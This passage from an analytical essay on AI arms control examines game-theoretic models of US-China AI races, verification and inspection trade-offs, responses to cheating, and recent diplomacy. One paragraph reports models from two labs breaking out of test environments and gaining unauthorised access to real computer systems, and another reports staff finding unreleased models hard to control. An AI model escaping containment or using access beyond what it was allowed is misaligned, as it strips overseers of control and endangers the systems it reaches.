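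Coe and Vaynman's formal model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and let G be the gain from success, divided by what the two sides together save by having an agreement. If arming costs nothing and both sides are very patient, a simplified version of their condition is that the chance of catching an unsuccessful attempt in each period must be at least

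λ(G − 1)/(1 − λ).

If λ is 10 percent and G is 2, monitors need only an 11 percent chance of catching the attempt. If G is 5, they need a 44 percent chance. With G still at 5, raising λ to 15 percent increases the required chance to 71 percent. Guarding against an AI violation that was both fast and decisive would therefore take very good monitoring, which is likely to be intrusive.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing else of military value, two states could always find an acceptable agreement, even if a cheater could quickly gain a decisive weapon and its victim could respond only slowly. The victim would be no worse off than without an agreement, since its rival could have built the weapon just as quickly. So an agreement that fails the breakout test may still be better than none. The argument is weaker for AI if complying means stopping one's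 own research, because a state that has dismissed its researchers and scrapped its chips will respond more slowly than it would have during a race.

AI inspections could reveal useful secrets. Daley writes that a monitor checking a large data centre might learn how quickly the country can put more chips to work, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Harack and colleagues add that armed forces which depend on AI chips won't want a rival to know where all the chips are. An enemy could use the locations to plan sabotage or an attack, and a competitor could use the laboratory's methods to catch up.

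How much inspections would reveal depends on what inspectors have to look for. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on making nuclear material, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning the material into bombs, which a state could do at almost any military base. A limit on very large training runs resembles the ban on making nuclear material, because the data centres are big, few and hard to hide, and confirming their locations wouldn't reveal much. Rules on research, on small training runs or on how armed forces use their models are more like the ban on making bombs, because inspectors would have to look almost everywhere.

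Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance while revealing less. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union both rejected unlimited inspections of their missile factories. They then agreed on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with the help of a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would serve a similar purpose. They also suggest putting monitored chips in containers that a state could move to secret locations.

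Daley calls this separation of evidence from secrets "filterability" and says nobody yet knows whether it would work against a determined state. Researchers have shown ways to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, which are much simpler than a whole inspection system. Better AI could also extract more from the same records. For example, a future model could combine a list of when a laboratory's chips were busy with satellite images and job advertisements to work out the laboratory's plans, even if the list seems harmless today. A state that fears this will share less, so its rival will have more doubts and ask for more access.

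Engineers can't settle how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

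### After detection

Detecting a violation does not undo it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that a state that expects to be caught may still cheat if it expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. He brought the problem to a wider audience in January 1961 with the article "After Detection—What?"

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé separated two kinds of military response to cheating. Restorative measures bring about the situation that would have existed without the agreement. Iklé thought they would be a weak deterrent, since a cheat that expects nothing worse can think "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the cheat worse off than before. But a cheat may doubt that the injured state will carry them out, because that state would have to spend more on defence and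 accept a more intense arms race.

Restarting one's own AI programme after a violation is a restorative measure, and by itself it would leave a secret violator with whatever lead it had gained. Punitive measures could include cutting off the violator's supply of chips, imposing wider sanctions or sabotaging its data centres. An agreement could also prepare a response in advance. For example, if every chip needed a new licence each month, the other parties could refuse to renew the violator's licences, and its chips would stop working within weeks unless it had tampered with them. Many governments would hesitate to give their rivals that much power over their economies.

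Punishment has to be severe if the prize is large. Suppose a state would gain 100 from an undetected violation and lose 10 if punished. To deter it, inspectors would need at least a 91 percent chance of catching the violation in time. If the state would lose 100 instead, a 50 percent chance would be enough.

Other countries may not join a response to a violation. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments in Iraq's, because the cheating didn't threaten them much. A violation that could lead to world domination would threaten everyone, so it might be easier to form a coalition against it. But the coalition would need convincing evidence early, when the only evidence might be an unexplained building with a large power supply. Roberts notes that several American accusations of cheating failed to persuade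 even friendly governments, and similar disputes over an AI agreement would delay the response.

### CFCs and AI side by side

The entries marked as conjecture depend on technology or events that nobody has yet seen.

| | Cheating on the CFC phase-out | Cheating on an AI limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of effect | Decades, because one year's emissions add little to the gas already in the air | Days to years to train a forbidden model; months to several years more for a decisive result (conjecture) |
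| Size of gain | Lower costs for some firms | A somewhat better model at the low end; dominance over all rivals at the high end (conjecture) |
| Who is harmed | Everyone a little, including the violator | Mainly rivals, or everyone if the violator loses control of its AI (conjecture) |
| Detection lag | About five years for CFC-11 | None for open withdrawal; almost none for declared chips with a monitoring system that states have yet to build (conjecture); months or years for a hidden data centre (conjecture) |
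| Possible responses | Keep complying while using publicity, aid or trade restrictions | Restart training, cut off chips, impose sanctions or sabotage data centres; whether any of these would work in time is conjecture |
| Reversibility | Slow but nearly complete, since the gas gradually breaks down | States can shut down data centres, but copies of a model may survive; a decisive lead might be permanent (conjecture) |

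## When would restraint be in a state's own interest?

A government that expects a forbidden AI project to end badly for itself has a reason to keep an agreement even if nobody would catch or punish it. A state that rushed to build AGI might lose control of it and suffer as much as its rivals. By contrast, a CFC smuggler damages the ozone layer that protects him, but the harm to himself is far too small to deter him. Researchers have used formal models to work out how large the risk of losing control must be before restraint becomes the better choice.

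### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

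Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But if there are n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. The two effects balance at

s = μ/(en),

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each picks s = 0.5, so the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. Five such teams would each pick 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. If the two teams were half as hostile, both would choose complete safety.

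Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The next table shows the results of their formulas for two teams with e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if μ = 1 | Chance of disaster if μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind also takes less care over safety. Inspectors who revealed each state's progress could therefore do harm if they didn't also hold the states to safety rules. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

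### A cost that both sides pay

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two states that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious state's chance of being first is x, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. With the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, a state's expected payoffs are as follows.

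| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State is cautious | 6 | 4.4 − c |
| State accelerates | 7.6 − c | 6 − c |

Against a cautious rival, accelerating brings 1.6 more and costs c. In general, a state does better to accelerate if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, mutual caution is also stable, and both states prefer it. Even an unlikely disaster can make c large enough, since a 1 percent chance of losing 160 makes c equal to 1.6.

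Abraham and colleagues assume that B is above zero, because the second state can still adopt what the first has built. This assumption leaves out the possibility that the winner subjugates the loser. If B is −30 instead of 2, the threshold for c rises from 1.6 to 8. A state that fears subjugation will therefore hold back only if it expects a rushed AGI to be five times as harmful.

In the right-hand column of the table, where the rival accelerates, c is subtracted from the state's payoff whatever it does. The state therefore gains 1.6 by accelerating too, however large c is. If c is 50, two racing states get −44 each, and neither will stop alone because it would then get −45.6. A higher c can make mutual caution stable, but in this model mutual racing remains stable too.

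*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about firms in a nearly winner-takes-all race. In what it calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the logic of nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a large enough shared catastrophe makes both sides hold back. Holding back gives a state a good chance of avoiding nuclear war, but it may not protect the state from an AGI that its rival builds. The paper finds that well-designed liability could deter firms, but no court could easily make a superpower pay damages.

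The result assumes that the second racer adds no danger of its own, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a different assumption would change the game. If a second racer lowered each side's payoff by a further 2, then in the example it would lose 2 to gain 1.6, so it would hold back even if its rival raced. Two hurried projects seem more dangerous than one, since either could go wrong, so mutual racing may be less stable than it is in the model.

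Where mutual caution is stable, a state still has to judge whether its rival will be cautious. In this model, it should be cautious as long as the chance that its rival accelerates is no more than

1 − (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

| Shared cost (c) | Largest acceptable chance that the rival accelerates, if B = 2 | The same, if B = −30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | None; the state accelerates anyway |
| 10 | 84% | 20% |
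| 40 | 96% | 80% |

A state is therefore more willing to rely on its rival when the shared danger is greater, and less willing when it would lose more from being exploited. An AI race may increase both the danger and the potential loss, and the outcome then depends on which grows faster.

### When the race lasts for years

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. In each round, AGI arrives with probability 1 − p and the game ends. Until then, both states earn something from ordinary AI. Suppose each stays cautious until the other accelerates, and then both accelerate until AGI arrives. If the earnings along the way are the same at either pace, mutual caution holds when

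c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

A state that breaks the agreement has an edge only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. But it suffers c whenever AGI arrives, because c falls on both states even if only one is racing. With B = −30 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, the threshold for c falls from 8 to 0.8. If the rival takes n rounds to notice, the chance that AGI arrives before it responds rises from 1 − p to 1 − pⁿ.

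| Chance of AGI in each round | Threshold for c if the rival responds after one round | The same, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 7.8 |

So an agreement is easier to keep while AGI is far off, and fast detection helps a great deal. But these thresholds are probably too low. In the model, a state that has raced alone for five rounds loses its whole advantage once its rival responds, whereas a real cheater would keep its head start. The model also keeps the chance of AGI the same in every round, though it would probably rise as the technology improved.

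What states earn before AGI arrives can matter more than AGI itself. A long wait for AGI, which Abraham and colleagues list among the things that help cooperation, helps only if caution earns at least as much as accelerating in the meantime. Suppose each state has to choose one pace for the whole race, B is 2, and accelerating alone earns 0.5 more per round than mutual caution. With a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, states collect earnings for an average of nine rounds before it arrives. The extra 4.5 raises the threshold for c from 1.6 to 6.1. Companies with better models usually sell more, so the case where accelerating earns more may be the more realistic one.

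*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose progress accumulates. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research moves forward at a steady, slower rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk grows with the gap. Firms that are level with each other pause if they are only a little too far ahead of safety research, but race if they are much too far ahead.

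The length of the pause may be part of the explanation. If safety research moves half as fast as firms can develop AI, a firm that has gone six months too far needs to wait a year, and one that has gone three years too far needs to wait six years. Each further step also adds no more risk than the one before. Faster safety research, a higher risk of disaster and more patience all favour pausing, although a race can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as development. The paper suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, governments that wait for the danger to become extreme may no longer have an incentive to stop.

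### A disaster worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a state would pause its work on superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Losing control of the system is worth −C to everyone. A state that races has a safety level s of 0.85, meaning a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no risk but falls behind by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. The smaller σ is, the more a state gains by cutting corners.

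If two evenly matched states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance to 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82 percent. Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and 1.5 is (1 − s)/σ. The four possible results are as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.182 − 0.123C |
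| State races | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Pausing is at least as good for a state as racing if C is at least 1.59 when its rival pauses, or at least 8.86 when its rival races. The second threshold is much higher because pausing while the rival races only reduces the chance of disaster from 15 percent to 12 percent, and the state that pauses probably loses the race. If the rival is pausing, a state that also pauses reduces the chance of disaster from 12 percent to zero.

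For other cases, let b stand for (1 − s)/σ and L for the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. The two thresholds are

- C ≥ W(1 − e^−b)L/(1 − s) − 1 if the rival pauses, and
- C ≥ sW(e^b − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1 if the rival races.

| Two evenly matched states, s = 0.85 | C needed to pause beside a pausing rival | C needed to pause beside a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
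| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

A smaller prize and greater uncertainty both favour a pause. With uncertainty (σ) at 0.2, cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning only from 50 to 68 percent.

Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

- In Preemption, C is so low that both states race.
- In Trust, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so both may pause or both may race.
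- In Safe Harmony, C is so high that both pause.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races.

For evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, Trust covers every C between 1.59 and 8.86. If one state is instead far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause once C reaches 1.35, even if its rival races. The weaker state won't pause until C reaches 3.56. Between those values, the weaker state races alone, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Above 3.56, both pause. A clear leader can therefore make a mutual pause more secure, provided the weaker state also thinks a disaster would be very bad.

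*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour among players who were losing. It also calculates that, for players who settle on one choice at the start, mutual safety becomes stable only when the maximum risk of disaster reaches about 52 percent, while mutual recklessness remains stable up to 92 percent. These figures are much higher than Roussel and colleagues' 15 percent because players in this game lose only their winnings in a disaster.

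The model includes subjugation only indirectly, through C, which depends on how bad defeat is. Whether a state should pause depends on how much worse a disaster is than defeat, divided by how much better victory is than defeat. For evenly matched states with σ at 0.1, this ratio must be at least 1.59 for a state to pause if its rival pauses, whatever W is. Suppose victory is worth 10 and a disaster −100. If defeat is worth 2, the ratio is 102/8, or 12.75, and a state should pause even if its rival races. If defeat is worth −30, the ratio is only 70/40, or 1.75, which is barely enough for a state to pause if its rival does. So a government can believe a disaster would be much worse than subjugation and still have good reason to race.

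A "pause" in this model also differs from a moratorium, because one of the two states always ends up with a safe superintelligence. Under a lasting ban, neither state would win and each would keep roughly what it has. Call the value of that outcome M, on a scale where victory is 1 and defeat is 0. If a lone violator were certain to win, it would expect 0.85 − 0.15C, so a ban is stable when C is at least (0.85 − M)/0.15. That threshold is about 2.33 when M is 0.5 and about 0.33 when M is 0.8. A government's satisfaction with the status quo may therefore matter as much as its fear of a disaster.

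### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust?

Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint relies heavily on this contentment. They assume that states mainly want to survive and regard domination by a rival as no better than human extinction. That makes C zero for W = 1, so two evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model would race. But a state that only wants to survive gains little from victory if an agreement already keeps it safe, so M is close to 1 and a ban is stable at any C. Katzke and Futerman add that victory might be worth less than it appears, since whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to end democracy at home.

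They also show how such a state could rationally race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. If inspections reduced the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the United States would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so they rely on inspections to show each side what the other is doing.

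They argue that these inspections could be far from perfect. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to race. But the payoffs make holding back alone only slightly worse than mutual racing, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If holding back alone were worth −100 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the state should hold back only if it thought its rival was less than about 7 percent likely to race.

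*Against racing to AGI* starts from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and changes them one at a time.

| Assumption added | Race alone | Neither races | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing brings catastrophic risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not get a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
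| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The catastrophic risks in the second row leave the game a prisoner's dilemma because they don't change the order of the payoffs. Racing remains the best reply to a cautious rival until the paper lowers the value of winning, and cooperation becomes strictly better only in the last row. This may understate the argument from danger. A state that races alone also takes risks, so its payoff of 4 should probably have fallen in the second row as well.

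The paper takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Its final payoffs favour racing in that case, since mutual racing is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. But it mentions that extinction might be much worse than a rival's domination. If that pushed the value of mutual racing below 0, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race.

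*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion because it leaves disasters out of the payoffs. It describes a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry, which resembles Grieco's formula for relative gains. If safety work slows a state down, the formula counts it purely as a loss, so both states do as little of it as they can. The paper justifies this by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. Some governments may well think this way, but this is an assumption about their priorities, and the prisoner's dilemma follows from it.

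### Two governments with the same information

Most of these models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face elections every four years, which can give short-term decisions too much weight. Suppose c is 3, but a leader counts only half of it because the harm might come after the next election. That leaves 1.5, just below the threshold of 1.6 in the earlier example, so the leader accelerates.

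Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments guide their companies. But a government may push a company towards more risk, and a rival may be ready to replace that company if it refuses. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude in a dispute over safety limits and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the deal's terms left the military a lot of freedom.

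More competitors usually make matters worse, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' formula. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. It also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to slow down together. Ignorance is safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but teams there choose a safety level once and can't make any agreement. Firms that want to slow down together over several years have to be able to see whether the other one is doing it.

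Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose that in Abraham and colleagues' example the United States believes c is 1 and China believes it is 5. The United States then accelerates regardless of what China does. China would prefer mutual caution, but if it knows what the less worried United States believes, it accelerates too. The same thing happens if both believe c is 5 but China wrongly thinks the United States believes it is 1. This is why Abraham and colleagues want governments to establish common knowledge of the risks, so that each knows what the other believes.

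The balance of power may be just as hard to agree on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could each believe they would win a race, even though at least one would be wrong.

Several of the models end when the first state succeeds. If the loser could still build its own system later, winning would be worth less, which favours restraint. But the loser's project would bring a second risk of disaster. If each project had an independent 15 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 28 percent.

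### Is the fear of losing control growing?

Roussel and colleagues argue that states act on perceived danger, and that this perception is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Later that year, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks. In polls, about 60 percent of respondents supported the six-month pause in 2023, and 64 percent of Americans said in 2025 that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

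This is good evidence that many people are worried, but weaker evidence that the worry is growing, because the polls asked different questions. Much of it also comes from the United States, so we can infer little from it about what Chinese leaders think. Policy has also moved in both directions. Roussel and colleagues count President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as a sign of rising concern, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

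Events in 2026 gave governments more concrete reasons to worry. OpenAI and Anthropic announced within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety before it was too late.

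People inside the companies also seem to have become more worried. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

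These employees know the technology well, but they don't negotiate treaties, and those who are alarmed may be more willing to talk to a reporter. A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) said that concern rose with seniority, but that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Companies would behave this way in Roussel and colleagues' Trust world, where each would stop if it could count on the others, but also if they cared more about profit than safety, as some of the employees who spoke to Mills suspect.

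A company's willingness to slow down alone would be stronger evidence, and there is some. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model over its possible cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said its own most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. OpenAI accepted a delay that its rival didn't, but delaying a product is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up what might be a decisive military lead.

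The most prominent government statement favored racing over restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's September 2026 claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese leaders may fear losing control, or they may only doubt that winning would bring such a large advantage. Either would make an agreement easier to reach, but if doubt is the reason, a Chinese breakthrough could quickly change their minds.

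Evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. The unreleased models that worried the employees had made advances that shocked researchers, and a mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A government could read such news as a reason to fear AGI or as a reason to get it first. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a state with c = 10 and B = −30 can accept up to a 20 percent chance that its rival will race. If it then decides that both the shared cost and the advantage of being first are twice as large, the limit is still 20 percent.

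## Does the belief in a decisive lead shape policy even if it is false?

A government acts on what it thinks a lead would bring and on what it thinks its rivals expect. Axelrod and Keohane use 1914 to illustrate the danger of acting on a false belief, relying on work by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. Before the First World War, European leaders widely believed that the side that attacked first would have a large advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways that brought up reserves in fact favoured the defender, but the leaders' generals had built their war plans on this belief. Germany intended to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia. France attacked as well, and about 27,000 of its soldiers died on 22 August 1914 alone.

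The belief that attacking would work was false, but it still endangered other countries. A Russian minister who thought attacking was hopeless still had to prepare for German generals who thought it would work. In prisoner's dilemma notation, the belief raised the expected payoff for striking first (T) and lowered the expected payoff for waiting (S), and leaders acted on these imagined payoffs.

Scott Sagan thinks this account gives too little weight to alliances. In *1914 Revisited* (1986), he argues that Russia had to attack Germany early to save France, because Germany could have defeated France first if Russia had stayed behind its own defences. If so, war might have broken out even if leaders had better understood how machine guns favoured defenders.

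Something similar could happen with AI. A government that doubts a lead would be decisive may still face a rival that is sure it would be and therefore cheats, neglects safety or attacks the government's data centres.

The parallel is weaker for cheating than for attacks. German armies did terrible damage in Belgium and France even though their plan failed. A state that breaks an AI agreement because it falsely believes in a decisive lead gets a better model and then finds that it can't dominate anyone. Its partner may have lost some business but can still defend itself. If the partner had known this in advance, it could have been almost as patient as governments were about the illegal CFC-11.

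A government that doubts a lead would be decisive may still act on the possibility unless it is very sure. In the earlier assurance game, a state that loses L when its partner cheats can accept up to a 1/(2 + L) chance of being cheated, which is 50 percent if L is 0. Now suppose the state sees a 95 percent chance that L is 0 and a 5 percent chance that a lead is decisive and L is 98. The average L is then 4.9, and the state can accept only a 14 percent chance that its partner will cheat.

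The two cases also differ in timing and evidence. Armies mobilised within days or weeks in 1914, so leaders had little time to discover their mistake, whereas a lead in AI would probably take months or years to produce new weapons. But the generals could have learned from the Russo-Japanese War, ten years earlier, what machine guns did to advancing infantry, while nobody has fought a war with the AI systems that might be decisive.

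### What governments and their advisers say

The American and Chinese governments both expect AI to bring large economic and military benefits. Official statements that the country leading in AI could permanently dominate every other state are much harder to find.

The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so an American official who mentions super intelligence may mean only today's models. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that all US government documents would adopt the term.

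In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House described a race for "global dominance" in AI and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This is a claim that the leading country would have a large advantage. Trump's later slogan, that whoever wins AI wins, is a stronger claim, but it doesn't specify what the winner gets.

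Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, complain that Washington takes the rivalry too lightly. They point out that the Action Plan mentions China only twice, that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 describes China mostly as an economic challenge, and that the 2026 National Defense Strategy describes a "decent peace" with China as possible. They want a harder line, but the passages they object to are good evidence that these documents don't predict a fight for world domination.

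Chinese officials mostly talk about using AI widely and governing it jointly. In May 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said China and the United States should work together to develop and govern AI for the common welfare, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to China's summary of the September talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

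Public statements can't settle what leaders privately think, because a government that expected a decisive lead would have good reason to hide that expectation. Announcing it would alarm everyone else.

Interviews give a less guarded view, at least on the American side. For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI spoke to 18 named experts, including a former national security adviser, a former navy secretary and senior staff of the nuclear weapons laboratories. None was confident that they could predict the future or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it couldn't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, thought AI's military effect would depend mainly on how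 well militaries absorbed it.

Pat Fitch of Los Alamos made one of the strongest claims for being first, saying that a country that quietly used AI to achieve fusion power or a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world". Even this claim is about economic dominance rather than disarming a rival.

Pruet and colleagues don't say how many of the 18 interviewees expected a decisive lead. All of them worked at American institutions, one of them at OpenAI, and many had left government. The interviews therefore show that well-informed Americans are uncertain, but they don't show what the current administration or the Chinese leadership believes. Pruet and colleagues worry that this uncertainty may have created "a period of false stability", in which governments put off costly measures because nobody can tell them whether AI will be decisive. If that is right, a single convincing demonstration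 could change policy quickly.

### What governments do

Governments' conduct is usually better evidence than their slogans, because it costs them something.

| | What a government might do if it expected a decisive lead soon | What the two governments have done |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Run a crash programme itself | The United States relies heavily on private companies |
| Chips | Sell its rival none that could train large models; buy as many as it can | The United States licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China; China has ordered few |
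| Publishing models | Keep them secret | China encourages open-source AI |
| Talks | Seek strict limits, or refuse any | Both discuss incidents and testing but reject a slowdown |

Companies are spending enormous sums on AI, but the spending is hard to interpret because they invest for profit, which doesn't require any belief in military dominance. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, according to Pruet and colleagues, and the largest cloud companies spent several times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing that year was about $140 billion.

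Chip exports are more informative because governments control them directly. The H200 is a powerful chip, though not Nvidia's best. A government that expected a decisive contest within a year or two would be unlikely to sell it to its main rival, and the rival would be unlikely to turn it down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese leaders seem to care more about long-term independence than about having the most computing power next year.

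American controls are getting tighter. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden-era rule on chip exports, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". But in June 2026 the department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and Dodge and Hochberg report that Anthropic then withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. (Later Fable models are public.) In November the department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

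China's support for open models also suggests that its leaders aren't counting on a secret lead. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) stresses the value of a thriving open-source ecosystem. But a country that is behind can publish its models to hurt the leading country's companies, which is how Dodge and Hochberg interpret the Chinese releases. China's armed forces could also still keep their own models secret.

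This conduct fits a belief in a large advantage better than a belief in a decisive one. It would also fit a government that thought a decisive lead was possible but many years away.

### Talks between the United States and China

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly from the start. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

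Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start AI talks again. Officials met in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. According to ThePrint, a source told Reuters before the meeting that Washington feared a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and wanted to raise the alleged copying of American models.

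At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". The summit also sped up work on military crisis communications, but it produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

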